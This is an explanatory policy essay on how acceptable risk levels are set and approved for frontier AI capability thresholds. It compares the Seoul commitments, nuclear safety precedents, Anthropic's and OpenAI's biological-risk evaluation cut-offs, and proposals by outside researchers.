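# Who approves the acceptable level of risk behind frontier AI capability thresholds

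## What capability thresholds imply about acceptable risk

A capability threshold describes a capability that an AI model might develop, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, at which its developer promises to add stronger safeguards or to halt. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, write these thresholds themselves. Much of the industry committed to this practice on 21 May 2024, when 16 of these developers, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

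Each signatory committed to publishing a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government announced that companies would take input from trusted actors, "including home governments as appropriate", when choosing the thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 nations at the same summit agreed to develop their own shared risk thresholds.

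Calling a risk intolerable implies some idea of how much risk would be tolerable. Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and a risk tolerance is the level of risk that a decision-maker has chosen to accept, whether or not anyone has written it down. A developer that releases a model always has one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with its system's help. The paper also observed that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The Seoul text let companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors, so a developer could keep its promise without stating what chance it would accept of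 causing a given number of deaths.

### Three kinds of threshold

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to measure. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and places extra duties on their providers. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute is only loosely related to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use a compute threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

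Capabilities are closer to harm, and developers can test for them. But the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y unspecified, and choosing those values is harder than choosing the form of the limit.

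A company can use a risk limit in two ways. In direct use, which is usual in other industries, it estimates the risk of a planned activity and compares the estimate with a limit it set beforehand. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Crossing the limit can also have milder consequences than a ban, such as having to tell the board or a regulator, who might hold a veto, or having to run deeper tests.

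In indirect use, the company or a regulator first sets the risk threshold, then builds a risk model, which maps how a capability could lead to harm. It uses this model to set the capability threshold, which is the capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold unless particular safeguards were in place. The developer can then test for that capability instead of estimating deaths every time it releases a model. Koessler and colleagues mostly recommended this indirect use. They wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions for the time being, without dictating them, because estimates of AI risk were still so unreliable. They also noticed that developers seemed to ask mainly whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely this was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be, since attackers may never get hold of the model.

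Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they directly address harm to society, which is what outsiders care about, while compute and capabilities are proxies for it. Risk thresholds also allow comparison. A developer that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately may unknowingly accept far more risk in one field than in the other. A common unit such as expected deaths would expose this, though they concede that risk estimates alone would do the same. Fixing a limit in advance ties the estimates to a decision and makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the result, that the result is fine. A regulator that imposes a risk limit can also let the company choose its safeguards, which avoids writing today's methods into law.

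One objection is that the risks are hard to estimate. There are few past AI incidents to count, the worst outcomes are rare, and nobody understands well why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might attack and how capable they are. A second objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has too many uses to foresee, and its supplier is not responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators would have to say which harms count, and that the case for counting a harm is strongest where a single event could cause it on a large scale and no other company downstream could be held accountable.

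The remaining practical objection is that a limit on estimated risk tempts companies to produce low estimates. A company that can no longer adjust its risk tolerance in hindsight can adjust its estimate instead. That still looks like an improvement, because outsiders can check an estimate by making their own, but they can't check a tolerance that was never stated. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate the risk at each step of a biological attack, from the idea through acquiring and growing the agent to its release. None of those people would then know which answer would suit the company.

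The last difficulty is choosing the level at all. Koessler and colleagues break it into three normative trade-offs. The first is how to weigh harms against benefits. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. That method would suit AI poorly, because revenue may not capture the value of a scientific advance. The second is how far the cost of reducing a risk should excuse leaving it in place. The third is whether, under uncertainty, it is worse to block a safe model or release a dangerous one. The more serious and irreversible the harm, the larger the margin of safety should be. The Dutch nuclear limit includes such a margin. It allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, and the allowed probability falls with the square of the death toll, so an accident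 ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely.

None of these trade-offs has a technical answer, and people will disagree about them. Koessler and colleagues reply that developers already settle them implicitly each time they release a model. They conclude that regulators are "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", with companies as a second best. They argue briefly that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies when a company's activity can harm outsiders. The point about incentives is hard to dispute, since a developer collects the revenue from a release while outsiders bear much of the risk. The point about legitimacy needs more support, because a regulator's authority usually comes from a legislature, which may never have asked it to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

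### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the choices interact. Suppose that two groups each make one serious attempt at a biological attack every year. Each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 2 × 0.005 × 10,000, or 100 deaths a year. This figure averages many years with no deaths and about one attack per century that kills 10,000 people.

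Now suppose a developer finishes a model that would double each group's chance of success to 1%. Releasing it without safeguards would add 100 expected deaths a year. The developer's safeguards stop 90% of the added harm, so releasing it with them would add 10.

Whether 10 added deaths a year is acceptable depends on the tolerance, which this calculation does not include. The same model, tests and estimates lead to different decisions under different tolerances. If the tolerance is 50 added deaths a year, the developer may release the model with its safeguards but not without them. If it is 5, the developer may not release the model until the safeguards stop 95% of the added harm. If it is 150, the developer does not need safeguards to release the model.

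Many people think one disaster with 10,000 deaths is worse than 10,000 separate deaths. A decision-maker who agrees can raise each death toll to a power slightly above one before multiplying by its probability. With a power of 1.2, an attack that kills 10,000 people counts as about 63,000 deaths. The safeguarded model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack each year, so its 10 expected deaths now count as about 63, and it no longer meets the tolerance of 50. Another model that caused one extra attack every year, killing ten people each time, would also add 10 expected deaths, but these would count as only about 16, so it would pass.

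The baseline matters just as much. If a rival has already released an equally helpful model without safeguards, the attackers' chance of success is already 1%, and the new model adds almost nothing to it even if its developer removes every safeguard. The risk a model adds to a chosen baseline is its marginal risk. The rival's release does not change the new model's absolute risk, which is the whole risk it poses after safeguards, whatever other developers do.

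| Rule | Added deaths a year, no safeguards | Added deaths a year, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 150 | 100, pass | 10, pass |
| Tolerance of 50 | 100, fail | 10, pass |
| Tolerance of 5 | 100, fail | 10, fail |
| Tolerance of 50, extra weight for large disasters | 631 (weighted), fail | 63 (weighted), fail |
| Tolerance of 50, rival's model in the baseline | about 0, pass | about 0, pass |

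For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the right measure, and Anthropic makes some use of it in its framework. But Koessler and colleagues found no agreement on whether the baseline should include current AI systems, or competitors' future ones. If the baseline includes them, each developer can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In the example, every developer could pass its own test even if an average of 100 more people died each year than would have without any of the models.

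A similar problem arises when each developer gets its own allowance. If ten developers each add 10 expected deaths, each stays within a tolerance of 50, but together they add 100 and double the original toll. US regulators of rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these with a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three together. The change barely affected the total risk allowed, but it made that total explicit. No comparable limit covers all frontier developers together.

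The example can also be worked backwards to find what a capability threshold implies about acceptable risk. Under a tolerance of 50 added deaths, a model without safeguards may raise the attackers' chance of success from 0.5% to at most 0.75%. The capability threshold should be set at that level of uplift, meaning how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model than without it. If safeguards stop 90% of the harm, the same tolerance allows a sixfold increase, to 3%. Conversely, a developer that requires safeguards only when a model doubles the chance of success has accepted up to 100 added deaths a year from models just below that point, even if nobody at the company calculated the figure.

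Calculating the risk that a real threshold accepts takes four numbers: how many people try to cause harm, how often they succeed now, how much the model helps them, and how many people die if they succeed. A developer can test only the third with any confidence, and even those test results are a proxy for risk. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but not to think that a threshold without a number is neutral about risk.

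### Nuclear power: levels set in public

Nuclear regulators were in much the same position for decades. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Congress required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define it. The regulators approved reactors on engineering judgement and cautious assumptions. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that they did not directly address how safe was safe enough or quantify the risk they were implicitly accepting. No method for calculating the overall risk of a US reactor existed until 1975.

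Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Britain's proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the safety regulator publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. He thought the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, and he wanted a document that the public, experts and Parliament could all give their opinions on. In December 1987 a minister told the House of Commons that the regulator planned to publish a discussion document (Hansard, 1987). It appeared on 4 February 1988, and the government described it to the Lords as "a contribution to public discussion" (Hansard, 1988).

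The result was *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), written for general readers by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed Britain's nuclear sites. HSE held that the final judgement also belongs to "the people who have to bear the risks", though it acknowledged that many experts considered the subject too difficult for the public or thought that discussing it would only stir up objections.

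HSE distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are ready to take it more or less as it is. HSE therefore set two limits. Its 1992 revision said that no member of the public should have to tolerate more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year from a large industrial plant. It treated a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and regulators need not press for costly improvements below that level.

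Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule known as ALARP. The operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Near the upper limit, the operator must spend heavily for even a small reduction, and near the lower limit it may not have to spend anything. HSE thus set out explicitly how to weigh cost against risk, and it ruled out cost as a justification for any risk above the upper limit of 1 in 10,000.

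HSE explained where its figures came from, so readers could object to each step. It looked at dangerous jobs and found that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of death that substantial groups of British workers ordinarily accepted. It reasoned that the public, who had not chosen the risk, should bear at most a tenth of that, which was also the average risk of dying on the roads. The 1 in a million figure was about the chance of being electrocuted at home. Readers could object that miners may accept a risk because they lack other work, or that the factor of ten is a round number with no derivation.

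HSE acted on some objections. Its governing body, the Health and Safety Commission, invited comments and published all of them in November 1988. Michael Barnes QC then examined the document at the inquiry into another power station, at Hinkley Point, and proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted that figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations but declined to apply it to every industrial plant. It rejected his proposed average limit of 1 in 5,000 for workers, because the average would depend on which workers one counted.

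Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the kind of limit used. If all the victims of the invented attacks lived in a country of 70 million, the safeguarded model would add 1 in 7 million to each person's yearly risk of death, well within HSE's broadly acceptable region. However, HSE treated disasters separately. From comparisons with the Thames Barrier and the chemical plants on Canvey Island, it inferred that a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster, and that society might reasonably demand a lower chance where it had a choice. The safeguarded model adds the same 1 in 1,000 chance, but of an attack larger than the disasters HSE had in mind. The Dutch formula would allow a chance of only 1 in 100 billion a year for 10,000 deaths, and the chance the model adds is a hundred million times higher. These limits were made for particular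 plants and structures, and nobody should apply them directly to a model that people can use anywhere. Yet Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have taken their levels from other industries or countries, and that few had weighed costs and benefits systematically.

The American process took longer and had more participants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended numerical safety goals, and in 1980 it offered a trial set. The set paired upper limits with lower goals and gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once (the power in the invented example comes from the committee's coefficient of 1.2). The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on an individual's risk of death. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed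 an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million. He argued that owners' financial interest in protecting their plants would often lead them to seek more safety than the public demanded.

The NRC held two workshops in 1981, at which people from industry, public interest groups and universities discussed ethical and political questions as well as technical ones. It published a draft for comment in 1982, tested a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the final policy in August 1986. Under the policy, nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The policy expresses these goals as two numerical targets. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not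 exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

The NRC changed the draft before adopting the final policy. In 1982 it wanted society's risk to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA, the American relative of ALARP), but it dropped those words from the goals in 1983. It also reduced the area for the cancer limit from 50 miles to 10, arguing that people close to the plant would receive most of the significant exposure. The final policy omitted a numerical limit on core melts and a price of $1,000 for each unit of radiation dose avoided. Two of the commissioners who agreed to the policy added separate views.

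The NRC excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material from its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Deliberate attacks are among the most discussed dangers of frontier models, and many capability thresholds concern them, so the best-known American precedent for a numerical safety goal does not cover this kind of harm. The goals also had limited force. In 1990 the Commission said they should be used to judge regulations in general, not to decide individual licences. In a 2000 paper, NRC staff described the 1986 policy as "not a regulation" but said it had influenced regulatory actions.

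The British figures were applied more directly to individual projects. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for a new reactor design, compared the design's estimated risks with targets that correspond to HSE's broadly acceptable level, to help show that the applicant had met ALARP. HSE had named that level despite warning that taking such estimates literally could be a mistake, and it still found them useful for deciding whether a plant was safe enough.

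A regulator can also undo a published rule publicly. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA, the rule that exposures be kept as far below the dose limits as is reasonable, from its radiation rules. It would keep only the limits, with stricter protective measures as doses approach them. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported that nuclear plants, hospitals and universities had worked under both ALARA and the limits for about 50 years. The proposal followed an executive order in which President Trump told the agency to adopt "science-based radiation limits". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the standard for exposure would stay the same. The limits would stay the same, but ALARA is also part of the risk tolerance, and without it exposures could gradually rise with no change to the published limits. *Nuclear regulator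 prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the agency was still preparing the change in late August.

### Proposing, approving, consulting and enforcing

Several bodies shared the work of setting the nuclear risk levels. In Britain, HSE proposed the figures after an inquiry told it to, and Barnes proposed a stricter figure. The Health and Safety Commission, whose members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public, approved the published standards under powers from Parliament. Anyone could comment. Nuclear inspectors enforced the standards by granting site licences and attaching conditions. In the United States, an advisory committee and several industry groups made proposals, and the commissioners approved a policy under the authority Congress had given the agency.

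Under the Seoul commitments, the developer both proposes and approves its thresholds. Governments may give input, but the commitments are voluntary, so the developer mostly enforces its own compliance.

Ratification here means approval of a risk tolerance by a body with recognised authority to decide for the people exposed to the risk. Consultation does not count, because the body that consults can ignore the answers, and neither does enforcement, because an inspector can apply a level that nobody with such authority chose. Ratification does not make a level correct, and it need not involve a vote by the people at risk. Nobody polled the households within a mile of each American reactor, for example. Ratification can also be partial. HSE had the authority to publish its limits, yet it ended its document by saying that Parliament and the public, not the regulatory authorities, should weigh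 the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Koessler and colleagues would have regulators define the level for AI, but HSE, the regulator that went furthest in doing so for nuclear power, did not think the final decision was its own.

For each case below, the questions are who proposed the level of risk, who approved it and by what authority, whom they consulted before deciding, who can enforce it, and how the decision can be reversed.

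## Evaluation cut-offs for biological weapons risk

Developers usually run tests before they release a model, rather than estimate deaths. For each test, someone has to choose an evaluation cut-off, the result at which the developer treats a capability threshold as reached or not ruled out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic published several of its cut-offs beside the results, so outsiders can see much of how the test scores led to the decision.

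### The decision on Claude Opus 4

A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy then requires safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers (separate AI models that block a narrow range of dangerous answers), payments to outsiders who find ways around those blocks, and tighter security against theft of the model.

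Anthropic reported its tests in the model's system card, a document of results published with the release. The most direct test was an uplift trial, which compares people with and without access to a model. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

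The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and people with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42%. Anthropic divided these scores by the control group's and reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The company acknowledged that a written plan is a weak stand-in for a real attack, which also requires materials, persistence and practical skill. It still used similar figures as cut-offs in the trial to be conservative, since a model may improve people's plans far more than their chances of carrying them out.

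This explains why Anthropic did not set the cut-offs higher for a written test, but not how it chose 2.8 and 5. The system card does not state how many attackers the analysis assumed, how often they would succeed or how many people would die. Anthropic withholds some cut-offs and results as sensitive, but shares the full assessment with its outside testing partners. There is good reason to keep attack scenarios secret, but it is harder to see how publishing an acceptable number of deaths per year would help an attacker.

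Opus 4's result, 2.53, was below the cut-off of 2.8, so the risk was acceptable by Anthropic's own figure. Anthropic nevertheless considered the result too close to the cut-off to rule out the threshold. Other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the model and reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled the threshold out and one above 80% would have ruled it in. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on 17, well short of the cut-off of 27. Anthropic gave no formula for combining these results, and people at the company weighed them and chose the more cautious reading.

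According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after its previous model to apply the stronger safeguards to its next, most advanced model, Opus 4, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to be ready before they became mandatory and to start improving them early. It also kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere had advised it on how an attack might unfold, which helps in assessing the risk but does not determine how much risk the public should bear.

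### The choices inside the test

Anthropic chose to consider attackers with basic scientific training, whether individuals or groups, for this threshold and a moderately resourced state programme for the next one, ASL-4. A model can help novices far more than experts, or the reverse, so a trial with one group is weak evidence about the other. The choice also affects the scale of the danger, because there are far more science graduates than state weapons programmes, but a programme is more likely to succeed. The trial participants differed from real attackers because they were paid contractors with a two-day deadline, while a determined attacker could take months.

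The baseline is just as important. Anthropic measures success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, so a rival's new model never makes its own look safer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defends this kind of choice. It calls judging each model only against others already on the market a "slippery slope", especially when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because nobody can recall them. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that, over time, more of the help attributed to a new model is help an attacker could get elsewhere. The developer may then restrict useful research without preventing any attacks.

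No model could have reached the cut-off of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans from everyone else would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75. Anthropic could therefore use these figures to clear a model or leave the question open, but not to show that a model had crossed the threshold. Yet elsewhere in the system card, it describes human uplift trials as typical of the tests that can show this. The ratio also depends on how strictly the graders mark. If a harsher rubric had given the control group 10% and Opus 4's group 48%, the same gain of 38 points would have counted as 4.8 times.

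In the invented example above, two groups a year each had a 0.5% chance of killing 10,000 people. If a model without safeguards made them 2.8 times as likely to succeed, it would add 180 expected deaths a year, and at 5 times it would add 400. Anthropic's assumptions may lead to far lower numbers, but outsiders who don't know those assumptions can't tell whether a 2.8-fold increase is acceptable.

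Averages from small groups are uncertain, so a company has to decide how to account for that uncertainty when it applies a cut-off. Anthropic gave margins of 13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6 times, which includes the cut-off of 2.8. On the same assumptions, the upper end of Sonnet 4's interval is about 2.5. If the margins are already 95% intervals, even Sonnet 4's uplift could be as high as 3 times. Raman and colleagues describe two possible rules. A developer can require the average to be below the cut-off, or it can require the upper end of the interval to be below it. Opus 4 meets only the first. Anthropic's decision fits the second, stricter rule, though the company did not say that it had used such a rule. When the interval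 includes the cut-off, Raman and colleagues would have the developer repeat the trial with more people.

The last choice is who bears the burden of proof. When Anthropic announced its decision on Opus 4, it explained that its policy requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. The company therefore has to show that a model is safe enough to go without the safeguards, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. This requirement constrains the company and decided the case of Opus 4, but the company itself judges whether it has met the requirement.

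The same release shows that a burden of proof is only as strict as the evidence accepted to meet it. To use ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to determine that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 ones, and it did so with confidence. Its evidence included two days of questioning by one outside expert and a set of biology questions for which it did not know where to set the passing score. It described its work on ASL-4 threats as preliminary. The conclusion may well have been right, since the model also did poorly on several harder computational tasks.

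### From test scores to judgement

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and classified it as "High" in biological and chemical capability. A model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was taking a precautionary approach.

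OpenAI relied on question sets and expert opinion. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that month and listed a trial only for Anthropic, although Raman and colleagues describe earlier trials by OpenAI and Meta. On questions about practical know-how, ChatGPT Agent beat the 63% benchmark for a strong PhD-level expert but did not beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. It scored below the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Seven specialists each tested it for a few hours. They thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and that the model's mistakes could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

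OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had already been on the cusp of High, and that the improvements since then, though each looked minor, could together carry a model across the threshold. This is a sensible answer to a weakness of cut-offs, because a company that only asks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last can miss a large total increase in danger. In 2026 OpenAI reasoned similarly about cyberattacks, when it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", the level above High.

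By September 2026 Anthropic was putting less weight on whether its models had crossed the 2025 biological threshold, which it now calls CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states that it is difficult to be fully confident either way. The company treats the model as having the capability, applies the safeguards, and judges the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". This judgment describes risk more directly than a ratio from a trial does, but it puts no number on "low", so readers can't tell whether they would call the same risk low.

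Anthropic changed the meaning of some of its cut-offs between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, a score above 80% on the long virology tasks was supposed to show that a model had crossed the threshold. In 2026, Anthropic called such a score "notable". Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%, and the company concluded that its capabilities "may cross" the threshold. In a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, the 2025 cut-off required success with at least one pathogen, while the lower of two levels of concern in 2026 required success with all ten. Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one. Anthropic doubts that this test still reflects real danger and intends to drop it. These changes probably didn't affect the model's release, since it already had the CB-1 safeguards, but they show how easily a company can revise a cut-off that it set itself.

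The difficult judgement in 2026 concerns CB-2, a threshold for novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits such work. Anthropic asked experts to rate one model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. In a harmless exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell plans by plant disease specialists from plans by other biologists, and the best team without such a specialist outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.

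Anthropic agreed that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in that exercise. It still judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, because the model rarely produced original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made errors that only experts would catch. Anthropic had already called this "a much less clear judgment" than before for Mythos 5, an earlier model in the series. MCNAIR noted in an outside review that the finding for Mythos 5.1 depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work. These may well be better evidence than automated tests, but they are harder for others to repeat. Anthropic restricted access to the model's more advanced biology capabilities anyway, so it did not rely on its judgement alone.

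### Two attempts to derive the numbers openly

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail the indirect method described above, in which a developer derives its tests from a stated limit on risk. Experts would estimate the probability of each step in the risk model, from capability to harm. For example, they might decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then become the test, so its scores are tied to real-world risk from the start.

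The risk model produces two cut-offs, one for a "key risk indicator", usually a measure of what the AI model can do, and one for a "key control indicator", a measure of how well the safeguards work. If the AI model reaches the first cut-off, the safeguards must reach the second, or the developer must stop development until they do. Any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determine the third. In the invented example, with a tolerance of 50 added deaths a year, an AI model that makes attackers 2.8 times as likely to succeed needs safeguards that stop at least 72% of the added harm, and one that makes them 5 times as likely to succeed needs safeguards that stop at least 87.5%.

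Anthropic published a capability cut-off for Opus 4, but it described its standard for safeguards only in words (they had to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse), and the system card contains no numerical risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses companies' policies using the method of Campos and colleagues, calls for risk modelling that shows why a given level of safeguards keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. Anthropic's threat analysis may contain such a model, but outsiders can't check it.

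The method does not determine what the numbers should be. Campos and colleagues give an example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a certain grade of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. They call the example fictional, do not justify its figures, and concede that linking test scores to risk remains difficult. They think regulators should set the tolerance through "democratically legitimate processes". Until that happens, they say, developers should publish their own tolerances, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The risks accepted by each developer would still add up, as in the earlier example of ten developers.

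Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose figures that a developer could use at once. They would regard a model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it met one of three conditions:

- It raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy or completeness of attack plans, or a similar score, by at least 25 points.
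- It takes a non-expert halfway to expert performance, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

They published a draft in November 2024, after a roundtable, and revised it after a workshop the following month. People from universities, industry, civil society and government took part in these meetings but did not necessarily endorse the result. (They also argue that companies should not set such levels alone.)

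Raman and colleagues' reasons support a cut-off in the middle. It should be higher than the smallest detectable effect, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to look for small effects. It should also be well below expert performance, because tests can miss capabilities and users can often get around safeguards or remove them by retraining the model. These reasons don't favour 25 over 20 or 35. The figure of 25 is the best-known number in an outside proposal, but it came from Anthropic, one of the companies it was meant to restrain. Raman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is roughly equivalent to Anthropic's earlier "Yellow Line", a rise of 25 points in accuracy. They apply it more strictly than Anthropic did, since Anthropic kept the phrase "substantial lowering of barriers" for its Red Line, where a non-expert reaches expert level.

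The two approaches to measuring uplift disagree about Opus 4:

| Cut-off applied to the 2025 trial | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: at most 2.8 times the control group | 1.70, within | 2.53, within |
| The same, at the upper end of the interval (margins read as standard deviations) | about 2.5, within | about 3.6, over |
| Raman and colleagues: less than 25 points above the control group | 17 points, within | 38 points, over |

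Crossing the Berkeley threshold would not always halt a release. Raman and colleagues accept that some thresholds should trigger stronger risk management instead, but they doubt that current safeguards are reliable enough to be given much weight.

A more serious difficulty is that Raman and colleagues use the same 25-point threshold for quantities that have little in common. A 25-point gain in the quality of a written plan may make almost no difference to an attack that fails in the laboratory, but the same gain in the probability of success is enormous if attackers hardly ever succeed now. In the invented example, it would raise each group's chance of success from 0.5% to 25.5% and add 5,000 expected deaths a year. The condition about expert performance might catch such a model sooner, but its 10-point minimum would still correspond to 2,000 additional expected deaths a year. Raman and colleagues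 intended their thresholds to be conservative, and for written plans they may be. They also write that anyone applying the thresholds should ideally add an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood, which would require a separate threshold for each quantity.

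## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic set and later revised its biological cut-offs under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023. The company has issued nine versions of the policy. The newest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current when updating its policy page on 2 December. The policy does not quantify the risk that the company accepts, but it specifies who decides whether a risk is acceptable and who can change the terms of that decision.

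### From a promise to a recommendation

The first version of Anthropic's policy described capability levels and the safeguards each would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, says the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The second version kept a similar rule. When Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic alone decided what counted as acceptable, but it promised to keep to that level whatever its rivals did.

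Version 3.0 withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. For each capability threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists the safeguards that the company plans to have regardless of what others do. It separately lists what Anthropic thinks all frontier developers would need to do to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". Anthropic calls this second list its industry-wide recommendations and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

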